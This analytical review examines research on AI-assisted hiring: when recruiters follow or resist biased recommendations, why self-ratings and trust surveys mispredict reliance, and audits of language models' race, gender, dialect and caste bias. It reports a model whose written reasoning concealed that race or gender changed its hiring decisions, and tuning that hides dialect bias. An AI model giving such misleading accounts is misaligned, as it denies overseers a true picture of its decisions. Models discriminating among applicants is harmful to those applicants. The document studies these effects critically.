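Professionals given the generic AI in the experiment would have done better on average by following its advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer account of the experiment, compares the applicants people chose with those the AI recommended. HR staff with the generic AI chose applicants who had completed 59.9 sums on average, while the AI's choices had completed 64.8. Bankers with the generic AI got back 109.8 points on average and would have got back 119.8 by following it. Professionals who worked alone did no better than chance. The AI had learned from the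 same 528 applicants, so its advantage would probably shrink with new ones.

The Commission's summaries of the experiment give quite different impressions. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) says that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Both are accurate, but the later summary, read alone, could suggest that overseers accepted whatever the AI recommended.

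### A weak pull is still a pull

The professionals rarely followed the AI, but its bias still affected their decisions. Those working alone tended to favour women and Germans. The conference paper reports that those who used the generic AI, which favoured men, discriminated against women instead. It also reports discrimination against Italian applicants.

The evidence on nationality is firmer than that on gender. In the longer account, the generic AI's grades for nationality clearly moved choices towards Germans, but its grades for gender had only a marginal effect. One part of that account describes the generic AI as reducing discrimination because it offset the existing preference for women. This preference reversed most clearly among male professionals, who favoured women when working alone and men when using the generic AI.

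The fair AI removed the average preference for women, but German professionals who used it still favoured German applicants. The AI ignored nationality, but leaving a characteristic out of an AI's calculation doesn't stop people from considering it.

The researchers conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic AI more when it agreed with them. They also found that people who said at the start that they preferred a certain type of applicant chose that type more often, but this preference affected their choices about as much with either AI as with none. This suggests a slightly simpler explanation, that the person's bias and the AI's bias roughly added together. Opposite biases could then cancel out, and similar ones could build up.

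Interviews with 13 of the professionals help explain why they did not correct the AI's bias. Many saw it as their job to represent their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One interviewee from banking found the AI's use of nationality understandable in economic terms, saying, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination.

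The interviewees also thought they could judge individual cases better than the AI, especially "soft" qualities such as how someone comes across in an interview. They considered characteristics together. For example, one compared an older German man with an Italian woman and reasoned that the man probably had a better-paid position and more work experience. This reasoning let nationality influence the decision, even though it resembles the judgement that human review is supposed to add. The professionals' results were no better than chance.

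The thirteen volunteers complained that they received no feedback on whether their choices or the AI's had turned out well, and no clear guidance on when to override a recommendation. A training course could address both complaints. Thirteen volunteers can't represent 1,411 people, but without feedback, anyone would find it hard to learn when to follow the AI.

### Why one group followed and the other did not

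The warning about discrimination can't explain why the European professionals followed the AI so much less than the American participants did. The Europeans followed the fair AI just as rarely, even though the researchers had assured them that relying on it would not lead them to discriminate by gender or nationality.

Payment by results is not an obvious explanation either, since most participants would have earned more by following the AI. But they received no feedback during the experiment, so they could not discover this. With money at stake, they may have preferred to trust their own judgement.

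The candidates probably matter more. The American participants saw four people with equally good work histories, which gave them little reason to disagree with the AI. The Europeans saw applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score, and most people have opinions about which of those should count. Before the task, the researchers also asked them how important each characteristic was and showed them their answers in a table. A banker who has just read that she values high income in applicants has a reason to reject a recommendation for someone who earns little.

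The amount of reading could also have contributed. Reading five résumés in four minutes is hard, and two recommendations reduce the work considerably. Comparing two applicants on six short facts takes much less effort, so there is less work for the advice to save.

Judging by the interviews, professional experience may have made people more confident in their own judgement. It did not make that judgement more accurate in this task, perhaps because predicting how many sums a stranger can do is very different from ordinary recruitment. Some interviewees also objected to how the experiment selected and weighted the applicants' characteristics.

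The two experiments differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. The most plausible explanation is that AI advice has the most influence when candidates are hard to tell apart and reading about them takes effort. Recruiters with many similar résumés face a task more like the American participants', even though their jobs are closer to the Europeans'.

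### When people reduce an AI's bias and when they add to it

Whether people "reduce" an AI's bias depends on what their decisions are compared with. When the AI was severely biased, the American participants made slightly less biased decisions than it recommended, but far more biased ones than they had made alone. The comparison with the AI's recommendations is useful for deciding whether to add a human reviewer to an automated system, but anyone deciding whether to give recruiters an AI tool needs to know how it changes the decisions they would make alone.

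Results from other hiring experiments are mixed. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) asked online workers to read eight short biographies and pick the four that belonged to people in a given occupation. For example, four might be surgeons and four physicians, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. Unlike the résumé-screening experiment, this task had right and wrong answers.

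People working alone found 52% to 61% of the right candidates, depending on the occupation. People advised by a neural network found 61% to 70%, and people advised by a simpler model based on the words in each biography found 66% to 75%, even though the two models were about equally accurate (78% to 89%) and the screen looked the same for both.

The effect on bias also varied by model. Some models reduced gender bias in people's decisions and others increased it. Peng and colleagues link this to how often people agreed with each model. When people agreed with an accurate model less often, their decisions were less accurate but also less biased. A person who ignores some of a model's advice, whether good or bad, avoids some of its bias but also loses some of its benefit.

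Peng and colleagues also gave some people recommendations chosen at random, and these people's accuracy did not fall significantly. This is weak evidence that people can recognise worthless advice, because their accuracy was not far above chance when they worked alone. Even following random advice fairly often would have lowered it only slightly.

In *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?* (Getahun, Shank and colleagues, 2025), participants rated candidates for a leadership position in electrical engineering, a field dominated by men. When the AI gave a candidate a raised score, people rated that candidate as more competent and more likeable, and when it gave a lowered score, they rated the candidate lower on both. Tie-breaking cannot fully explain these results, because participants rated candidates instead of choosing between them. High scores helped male candidates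 more than female ones, so an AI that gives men and women the same scores could still widen the gap between them if people believe its high scores for men more readily. Getahun and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary.

The best evidence from recruiters at work comes from Denmark, where people reduced the AI's skew. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled between April 2023 and July 2025 at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. An AI suggested 100 candidates for each vacancy from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the suggestions or search for candidates themselves, and they usually contacted about 20 people per vacancy.

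Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected from the database by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity. For the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters looked at the AI's suggestions, the ratio was 0.71 among the AI's top picks. It was 0.79 among the people recruiters contacted from the AI's list and 0.88 among those they found afterwards through their own searches. The ratio for everyone they contacted was 0.85.

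The ratio was 0.81 on vacancies where recruiters skipped the suggestions. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together produce fairer lists than either does alone. The data don't establish this, because recruiters chose when to use the AI, often based on how difficult the job seemed or which industry it was in, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. The improvement from 0.71 to 0.79 is more reliable because it compares the AI's picks and the recruiters' picks for the same vacancies.

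The ratios also compare women and men across the whole database, without matching their qualifications for each job. Differences in occupation could explain part of the gap, so 0.71 does not measure how badly the AI discriminated, although the recruiters clearly chose relatively more women than the AI did.

Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming, consciously or not, for a more diverse list. That would have been difficult, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and gender from recruiters. It seems more likely that the recruiters judged work experience differently from the AI, and that this happened to favour women. In the American experiment, by contrast, the names and memberships on every résumé pointed to the candidate's race. The Danish recruiters could also search thousands of other CVs and contact every suitable person they found, so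 they did not have to use the AI's advice to choose between equally qualified candidates.

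## Why people's ratings of AI advice do not predict their reliance on it

At the end of the résumé-screening experiment, Wilson and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's recommendations had been "very important", "moderately important" or "not important" to their decisions. Those who answered "not important" had largely made up their own minds under one kind of bias, but under the other they had followed the AI about as closely as anyone. A manager who used these answers to decide who needed training could therefore miss people who rely on biased advice.

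### What people said and what they did

Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, severe congruent bias (in line with the stereotype) changed how often they favoured White candidates by an average of only 4 percentage points, compared with their choices without AI. Severe incongruent bias (against the stereotype) changed it by 49.3 points. Among all participants, the shifts were about 34 points for congruent bias and 42 for incongruent bias, averaged across high-status and low-status jobs. People who dismissed the advice therefore resisted the familiar bias much better than others did, but not the unfamiliar one.

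Participants also rated the quality of the recommendations as good, fair or poor. Those who answered "poor" were still 44.6 points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI severely favoured non-White ones.

People who rated the advice as important or good did tend to make more biased decisions. The researchers also built a statistical model of people's choices by starting with every plausible predictor and removing those that did not improve it. The final model kept both ratings but not hiring experience, familiarity with AI in hiring, implicit association test scores or stated beliefs about race and status.

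However, a separate analysis of how much each factor contributed to the model found that the ratings contributed very little. The AI's recommendations and the status of the job accounted for about 91% of what the model explained, the importance rating for 2.1%, and the quality rating for 0.9%.

The predictors that dropped out may matter more than this result suggests. When Wilson and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method designed for prediction, stated beliefs about race and status contributed about as much as the importance rating, and familiarity with AI and implicit association scores also helped. Only hiring experience still contributed almost nothing. The study measured familiarity as how much people had heard or read about employers using AI, which is weak evidence of whether they could evaluate its advice.

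### A weak measure

Each participant gave one importance rating covering all three sets of recommendations, so someone who relied on the neutral set and ignored the severely biased one could not report the difference.

The rating also came right after participants had answered 16 questions about the status and competence of White people and one other racial group. By then, many could probably guess that the study was about race, which gave them a reason to play down the AI's part in their choices.

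The word "quality" was also ambiguous. Participants believed that the study compared AI recommendations with human ones, so some may have rated how often the AI agreed with them. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so "good", the answer just over half of participants gave, was defensible even for heavily biased advice.

A bigger problem is that no participant saw both congruent and incongruent bias. The 4-point and 49.3-point shifts come from two separate groups of people who called the advice unimportant. The groups had seen different advice, so "unimportant" may have meant something different in each.

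The groups may also have been small. The paper's appendix charts how many people gave each answer but doesn't list the counts. If a quarter of the 528 participants chose "not important" and were split evenly by direction of bias and job status, each group would have 33 people, and its percentages would have a margin of error of up to 17 points. A difference as large as the one between 4 and 49.3 probably wouldn't be due to chance, but the exact figures might be unreliable.

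Wilson and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and warn that their method of choosing predictors should not be used to test hypotheses. Keeping the predictors that work best in one dataset will also keep some patterns that arose by chance. The contrast between the two kinds of bias is worth testing in another experiment, but it isn't yet an established fact about sceptical people.

### Why might sceptics follow unfamiliar bias?

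Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognised the more obvious bias and missed the other. A recruiter who distrusts AI has probably heard that it favours White candidates for well-paid jobs, so she would recognise that pattern and ignore the advice, but see nothing wrong when the AI did the opposite. This explanation fits both figures, but nobody asked the participants what they had noticed. If familiar bias were easier for everyone to spot, participants as a whole should also have resisted it more, but the two kinds of bias were about equally influential for high-status jobs.

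People may instead have noticed the unfamiliar bias and approved of it, but participants as a whole did not favour Black engineers on the first screen, when they had no AI. Someone who thinks employers have long passed over Black engineers might welcome an AI that favours them, and might truthfully call its advice unimportant because she already agreed with it. But she could also have favoured those candidates without the AI.

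Approval is a weaker explanation for low-status jobs, where incongruent bias takes interviews away from non-White applicants and gives them to White ones. Few people would see that as correcting an injustice. The 49.3-point shift appears to be an average over both kinds of job. Without AI, participants as a whole favoured White candidates for high-status jobs in 49.3% of decisions (the matching number is a coincidence), so they could move at most 49.3 points towards non-White candidates. If the people who dismissed the advice started from the same point, they must have moved at least 49.3 points towards White candidates for low-status jobs, which approval can't explain.

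A third possibility is that people inferred their ratings from their choices, since few can remember exactly how much a green tick beside a candidate's name influenced them. They might conclude that the advice had mattered if they had mostly agreed with it, and that it had not if they had mostly disagreed. This fits the results under congruent bias, where people who called the advice unimportant had mostly disagreed with the AI, but under incongruent bias the people who called it unimportant had mostly followed it. Embarrassment doesn't explain this difference either. People have most reason to deny following advice that matches a racial stereotype, so those who denied it should have shifted more under congruent bias than they did.

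Advice could also change a person's judgement without her noticing. If a tick leads her to read one résumé first and look for its strengths, that candidate may really seem better by the time she chooses, and she would attribute her choice to the résumé. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a similar effect in an experiment by Li and colleagues. People's confidence in their own judgement tracked the confidence that an AI expressed, and those who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident after it was gone. But an unconscious influence should work in both directions, so it does not explain why the shift was only 4 points under congruent bias.

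The figures fit best if advice influences people without their awareness and they resist only when they recognise a bias. That explanation combines two of the others to fit some of the least reliable numbers in the experiment, so it needs its own test. The explanations do make different predictions:

| Explanation | What a new experiment should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| People miss the unfamiliar bias | They follow the advice less once someone points out the pattern |
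| People approve of the bias as a correction | They keep following it after someone points out the pattern, but resist advice that favours White candidates for low-status jobs |
| People work out their ratings from their choices | Their ratings change if someone first tells them how often they agreed with the AI |
| Advice changes judgement without awareness | When asked whom they would have chosen alone, they name the AI's picks more often than people without AI choose those candidates |

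Researchers would need to show each participant both directions of bias for jobs of the same status, and have them rate the advice after every screen. It would also help to include a bias with no social meaning, such as one that favours surnames from the first half of the alphabet, which would be unexpected but correct no injustice. If sceptics followed it as closely as they followed the incongruent bias, researchers would not need to assume that sceptics approved of either bias.

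### Trust questionnaires and behaviour

Even questionnaires better than a single three-point question predict reliance poorly. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automated systems and their dependence on them. The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted a system more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied how reliable the system was, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A hospital that surveyed its doctors after improving an alert system could therefore see a large rise in trust and overestimate how much the doctors' behaviour had changed.

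Even a strong correlation between trust ratings and reliance would not show that doctors relied on the alerts appropriately, because those who trusted the alerts more might follow more wrong ones as well as more right ones. Raees and Papangelis conclude from recent experiments that researchers cannot tell from trust ratings whether reliance is appropriate. Still, 20 of the 22 studies in their review collected subjective ratings alongside records of people's behaviour.

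When people are asked to rate their trust may also matter. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that a person's general tendency to trust does not predict reliance on AI. The paper proposes a narrower test that compares the trust people report at the end of one problem with what they do on the next problem when the AI disagrees with them. Trust can rise or fall as a person watches a system succeed or fail, so a rating from a minute earlier is more likely to predict their next decision than a personality questionnaire. A rating collected at the end of a training course may come weeks before the decisions it is meant to predict.

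### Self-rated skill and real skill

Courses in AI literacy often ask people to rate their own knowledge, but those ratings have problems too. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on this. In the first, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once for each. Afterwards they estimated how many they had got right and rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire.

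Participants using ChatGPT got 13.0 questions right on average but thought they had got 16.5. People in an earlier study had scored 9.5 on the same questions without AI, so ChatGPT probably helped, but ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. Participants were also poor at telling which of their answers were right: their average confidence was 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones.

People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more, but did not score any better. The correlation between self-rated technical understanding and overestimation was 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second, so this understanding accounted for about 4% of the differences in overestimation. The link was weaker for self-rated ability to appraise AI critically, and there was no reliable link for practical use. These data support a more modest claim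 than that of Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, who says in Aalto University's press article *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

Fernandes and colleagues measured only self-reported AI literacy, which they acknowledge may not reflect real skill, so it is also unclear whether literacy itself mattered. People who tend to rate themselves generously will probably rate both their AI knowledge and their test performance highly. That alone could produce a small correlation, even if teaching people about AI had no effect on their confidence.

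The second experiment also does not fully support the press article's title. It included a group who worked without AI, and all participants expected a small bonus for estimating their scores accurately. Using ChatGPT raised people's scores, but they still overestimated them by 3.8 questions, about the same as the 3.9 for people without it.

Koch interprets the Aalto findings as a "decoupling", in which AI improves people's work faster than it improves their understanding, and they then judge themselves by the work. The second experiment fits a mild version of this idea, in which self-assessment fails to improve, but doesn't support the stronger version, in which AI makes self-assessment worse. Koch also cites an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which people who overestimated their own competence relied on AI too little. An overconfident doctor might accept an AI's diagnosis because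 she is sure she would have spotted a mistake, or reject it because she is sure of her own diagnosis, so a trainer can't tell from her confidence alone which she will do.

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, found the same problem in a tool for recruiters. They showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, modelled on an existing product. The managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful it was, and whether they could act on its information. They also judged five statements about it, such as that the second-ranked applicant had more suitable skills, as "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". Each manager then repeated the ratings and judgements for a version with one of three kinds of explanation.

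All three kinds of explanation raised the managers' ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale but did not improve their understanding. Managers at every level of self-rated AI literacy judged fewer statements correctly when they were given an explanation of the system's general ranking criteria. The middle group rated this version about half a point higher than the plain dashboard, but judged 2.2 out of five statements correctly, compared with 2.7 for the plain dashboard and 1.7 expected from guessing. Explanations of what would have to change for a different result lowered the comprehension scores of managers with low self-rated literacy and made no clear difference to the others.

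On the plain dashboard, managers who rated their AI literacy highest generally understood less than those who rated it lowest. Their groups averaged 2.0 to 2.5 correct statements, compared with 2.7 to 2.9. One group with high self-rated literacy did improve, from 2.0 to 3.4, when shown which features had influenced the ranking. But this group had started with the lowest score of any, for reasons Kalff and Simbeck could not explain, so part of the gain may be a return to a more typical level.

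No group saw the plain dashboard twice, so tiredness or irritation at repeating the questions may have lowered some later scores. The managers also did not choose any candidates, so the experiment measured understanding rather than reliance. Even so, a vendor who asked only whether customers liked the new dashboard would have counted all three explanations as improvements.

Professional experience is easier to verify than self-rated knowledge, but it does not predict reliance in a simple way either. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Both groups had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI gave a wrong verdict without an explanation, tutors gave the same wrong answer 66% of the time and the public 76%. Without AI, both groups got slightly more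 than half of these cases wrong, so the wrong advice misled tutors less. But tutors also overrode more of the correct advice, and overall they were less accurate than the public. Their training seems to have made them more reluctant to accept advice without making them better at judging it.

### Evaluating a course by questionnaire

Suppose a company trains 200 recruiters, and 85% of them say afterwards that they feel better able to judge AI recommendations. They may be right, or they may resemble the HR managers who liked the ranking criteria and understood less. The company can't tell which from the questionnaire, because both groups would give the same answer.

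Comparing people's self-ratings from before and after a course doesn't show whether they have become better at judging when to rely on AI advice. A recruiter who learns some technical vocabulary may rate herself higher while making the same decisions as before. Another may rate herself lower because she saw in an exercise how many bad recommendations she accepts, and she may have learned more than the first. Her drop in confidence could therefore be a good sign, but we could only tell by looking at her decisions.

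Self-ratings are also a risky way to choose who needs training. A recruiter who says she ignores the tool may do so when it shows a bias she expects, but still follow it when the bias is unfamiliar. If the pattern in the résumé experiment holds up, excusing her from training would leave out someone who needs to learn about unfamiliar bias.

Questionnaires are still useful for things that only the participants can report, such as whether the course was clear, whether they feel free to disagree with the system in front of their manager, and whether they have time to check its advice. A trainer can also make self-assessment part of the test. After 20 practice cases, she could ask each recruiter how many wrong recommendations he accepted and then show him the actual number. A recruiter who guesses two when the number was seven learns that he accepted more bad advice than he realised, which he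 could not have learned from rating his own confidence.

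## Familiar and unfamiliar patterns of bias in AI recommendations

In the résumé-screening experiment, people who called the AI's advice unimportant mostly resisted bias that matched a racial stereotype but followed bias that went against it. This matters because real systems do not always favour White men. Researchers audit these systems by giving them applications that differ only in a sign of race, gender or another characteristic. They have found language models that favour women or Black candidates, models that favour neither, and models whose preference changes with the question.

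### How a model comes to favour one group

A language model learns from human writing, which contains stereotypes about who is competent and who does which job. That writing also contains patterns that have little to do with stereotypes, such as how often each name appears. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. A screening tool can use such a model to rank résumés by their similarity to a job description.

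The researchers put different names on the same résumés. At first, the White names were about five and a half times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, in line with the two groups' shares of the American population. The models favoured White names in 85% of tests. When the two sets of names were about equally common, the models favoured Black names in 14 of 27 tests and White names in 6. Changing how common the names were, which is unrelated to anyone's ability, changed which race the models favoured more often.

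The models' preferences did not match the make-up of the workforce either. One model favoured women for engineering jobs, although only about 15% of American workers in that category are women.

Removing names from résumés doesn't necessarily remove bias, because other details can act as proxies for race or gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a line about membership in a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The open models they tested favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White.

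Colleges also differ in prestige, so Karvonen and Marks looked for evidence that the models were responding to race. They measured how a model's internal activity differed on average between texts about Black and White people. They then shifted its activity to the midpoint of that difference while it read the résumés. This removed most of the college effect, even though they had measured the difference on unrelated texts.

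Ordinary wording can also be a proxy for gender. Wilson and Caliskan cite research by Parasurama and Sedoc, who found that words like "cared" and "volunteered" were more common in women's résumés, and words like "repaired" and "competed" in men's. Human readers may use the same clues. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers can infer an applicant's gender from a résumé without a name.

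After initial training, developers tune a model, often with people's ratings of its answers. This can reduce, reverse or hide a bias. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models expressed positive attitudes to African Americans when race was explicit, but made highly negative associations when only dialect signalled race. Tuning on human feedback appeared to widen this gap.

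The last influence is the prompt, which the employer or software vendor writes. The models that Karvonen and Marks studied showed almost no bias in a simple test with an instruction not to discriminate. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page to the prompt. With the same instruction, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White candidates.

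Asking the models to reason before answering removed this gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. An employer could therefore create a racial gap by adding text that never mentions race, and would have no obvious reason to expect it.

### Bias that follows the stereotype

Some recent audits still find the familiar pattern. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six publicly downloadable models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1, act as recruiters, and varied the wording of the job advertisements. "Agentic" wording, which stresses qualities like drive and independence, lowered the models' scores for women. "Communal" wording, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed this. Wording that subtly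 signalled exclusion lowered scores for non-White candidates.

On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation), the effect was about 0.31 for women and between 0.65 and 0.76 for non-White candidates. These figures measure how consistently the scores differed, so an employer can't use them to work out how many interviews anyone would lose. Newer versions of some of these models may respond differently.

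A model can also follow a stereotype in one answer and contradict it in the next. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé, and rated her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. Some models recommended paying women about 89 cents for every dollar they recommended for men. A recruiter who saw only the shortlist would think the system favoured women.

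### What the retrieval test shows

The "moderate" bias in the résumé-screening experiment came from a test like Wilson and Caliskan's that used the same three embedding models. For this test, Wilson and colleagues created 16,384 résumés by adding different names and memberships to 64 work histories. White candidates made up between 61% and 83.5% of the top tenth.

The highest figure, from the comparison with Black candidates for high-status jobs, represents a large bias. The two groups had equal numbers of résumés, so a White candidate had about a 17% chance of reaching the top tenth and a Black candidate about 3%. Results also varied widely around the averages. In high-status jobs whose workforce resembled the American population, White candidates took 47% of the places when competing with Hispanic candidates. In the other high-status jobs, they took 98% when competing with Black candidates.

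White candidates also did better in low-status jobs, with 69.5% to 83% of the places, although the stereotype about race and status would predict the opposite. The result fits Wilson and Caliskan's suggestion that these models treat White and male as defaults, whatever the job.

The test shows that signs of race can strongly affect how these three models rank otherwise identical résumés. It is weaker evidence about hiring tools in general, for several reasons:

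- All three models derive from the same one, Mistral-7B, and one of them is a further-trained version of another. Their agreement is not like that of three independent systems.
- Non-White candidates' résumés named their race, as in "Black Student Union", but White candidates' résumés said only "Student Union". Some of the gap may come from the extra word.
- The researchers chose names that people strongly associate with each group. If the White names were also more common, frequency may explain part of the result, as it did in the 2024 test.
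- Each job had only four work histories, repeated under many names. Real applicants differ much more from each other, which would leave less room for names and clubs to decide the ranking.

The bias in the experiment was therefore realistic in that real models had produced it, but the figures are not an estimate of how biased a typical recruiter's software is.

### Bias against the stereotype

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the direction of bias can change. The researchers gave 14 language models pairs of applications for 6,006 real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. The table shows the difference in "yes" answers, in percentage points, for five of the models.

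| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured White names or men. The other 13 models came out in 2024 or later. Nine of them favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear racial gap. Gao and colleagues think developers' tuning first reversed the bias and later reduced it. That is plausible, but they tested only the finished models, and just one of those dates from 2023.

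Most of these gaps are small. If a model with a one-point gap screened 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants with the same qualifications, about ten more Black applicants would get through. A recruiter who sees five résumés at a time would never notice the gap, but it could affect hundreds of applicants to a large employer.

Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps, of up to 12 points, always in favour of Black candidates and women. They also checked whether the models' written reasoning revealed the bias. In one test, they examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender, and a recruiter who read it would have found an ordinary argument about skills and experience.

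Whether these results count as stereotype-incongruent depends on the job. Karvonen and Marks used résumés from information technology, which generally pays well, so a preference for Black candidates goes against the stereotype about race and status. Gao and colleagues used entry-level jobs, such as assistant and coordinator, which are harder to classify. A preference for Black names in those jobs is the opposite of what researchers usually find with human employers, but it does not necessarily go against that stereotype.

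At least some newer models show little bias in either direction. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. The models did rate Black job applicants slightly higher, by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The audit used short prompts and only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, so it doesn't show how the same models would respond to a longer, more realistic prompt.

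### Patterns that appear only in combination

An audit that looks at race and gender separately can miss a bias against a particular combination of the two, such as Black men. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Black candidates as a whole scored only 0.07 points below White candidates, which could easily have been chance. But this average combined two opposite effects. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

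If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of all candidates would get a job. A Black woman's chance would be 1.7 percentage points higher than a similar White man's, and a Black man's would be 1.4 points lower. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models also favoured White men over Black men, in all 27 tests. Those tests used the more common White names, though, so name frequency may have contributed. Gao and colleagues report race and gender gaps separately for their newer models, so their results don't show whether Black men still do worse.

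Evidence on other characteristics is thinner. Wilson and Caliskan cite a 2024 study by Glazko and colleagues, in which ChatGPT ranked résumés that mentioned a disability-related award highest only 25% of the time, although an award would normally help a candidate. On age, Gao and colleagues point to a court case against Workday, whose screening software most of the largest American companies use. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the company must face claims that its software discriminated against older workers, Black applicants and women. The ruling does not establish whether the software discriminated or by how much.

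Hofmann and colleagues also found that models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. A test that varies only names could therefore miss a bias against people who write in a dialect.

A model might also favour text written by AI over text written by people. That would disadvantage applicants who write their own résumés, whatever group they belong to. The résumé-screening experiment could not have revealed such a preference, because ChatGPT-4o wrote every candidate's work history.

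Bias can also follow social divisions that an American or European reviewer wouldn't think to check. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four recent open models with surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects. They found no significant difference overall, but scores for some individual pairs differed widely. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored one version of a surgeon's résumé at 30 under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under the name Rahul Tiwari. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction, so a reviewer who saw only one pair could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the system.

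### Why audits disagree

Two audits of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5 reached opposite conclusions, according to *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening, while the other found none but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. Neither team necessarily made a mistake, because small choices in an audit's design can change its result.

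One such choice is the form of the question. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) had models choose between an equally qualified man and woman. They picked the woman between 1.4% (Ministral) and 87.3% (Gemma) of the time. When Gao and colleagues asked a later version of Gemma about one applicant at a time, the gap between women and men was only 0.18 points. The change of version may explain part of this difference, but a forced choice also magnifies small preferences, because a model that slightly favours women can pick the woman nearly every time when it must choose between equal candidates.

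Yes-or-no questions can hide differences in how a model rates candidates. In Roy and colleagues' tests, removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72 to 59.5, but the model still recommended shortlisting the candidate every time. An equally large penalty for a candidate's race would also have left the shortlist unchanged, and would have appeared only when an employer ranked candidates by score.

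Lukk tested the effect of format by having 14 models judge requests for financial help. The models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked several requests together. The models also divided $10,000 among several applicants. When the requests differed only in the applicants' names, the racial gap was $36, because the models usually split the money equally. The gap rose to $121 when the requests also told different stories, which made the test less obvious.

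Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending and triage, and did not find it. But the first candidate in a list of four gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least as large as any they found for race. Roy and colleagues found the opposite order effect. Their four models were better at recognising the stronger of two résumés when it came second, and two of the models usually chose the weaker résumé when it came second. If an audit always listed White candidates first, an order effect could therefore look like racial bias for or against them.

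Audits also need something to compare a score with. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to an otherwise identical version without a name. One Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. Someone who compared only the Black names with the nameless résumé would have reported a penalty for Black candidates and missed the penalties for Hispanic and White candidates.

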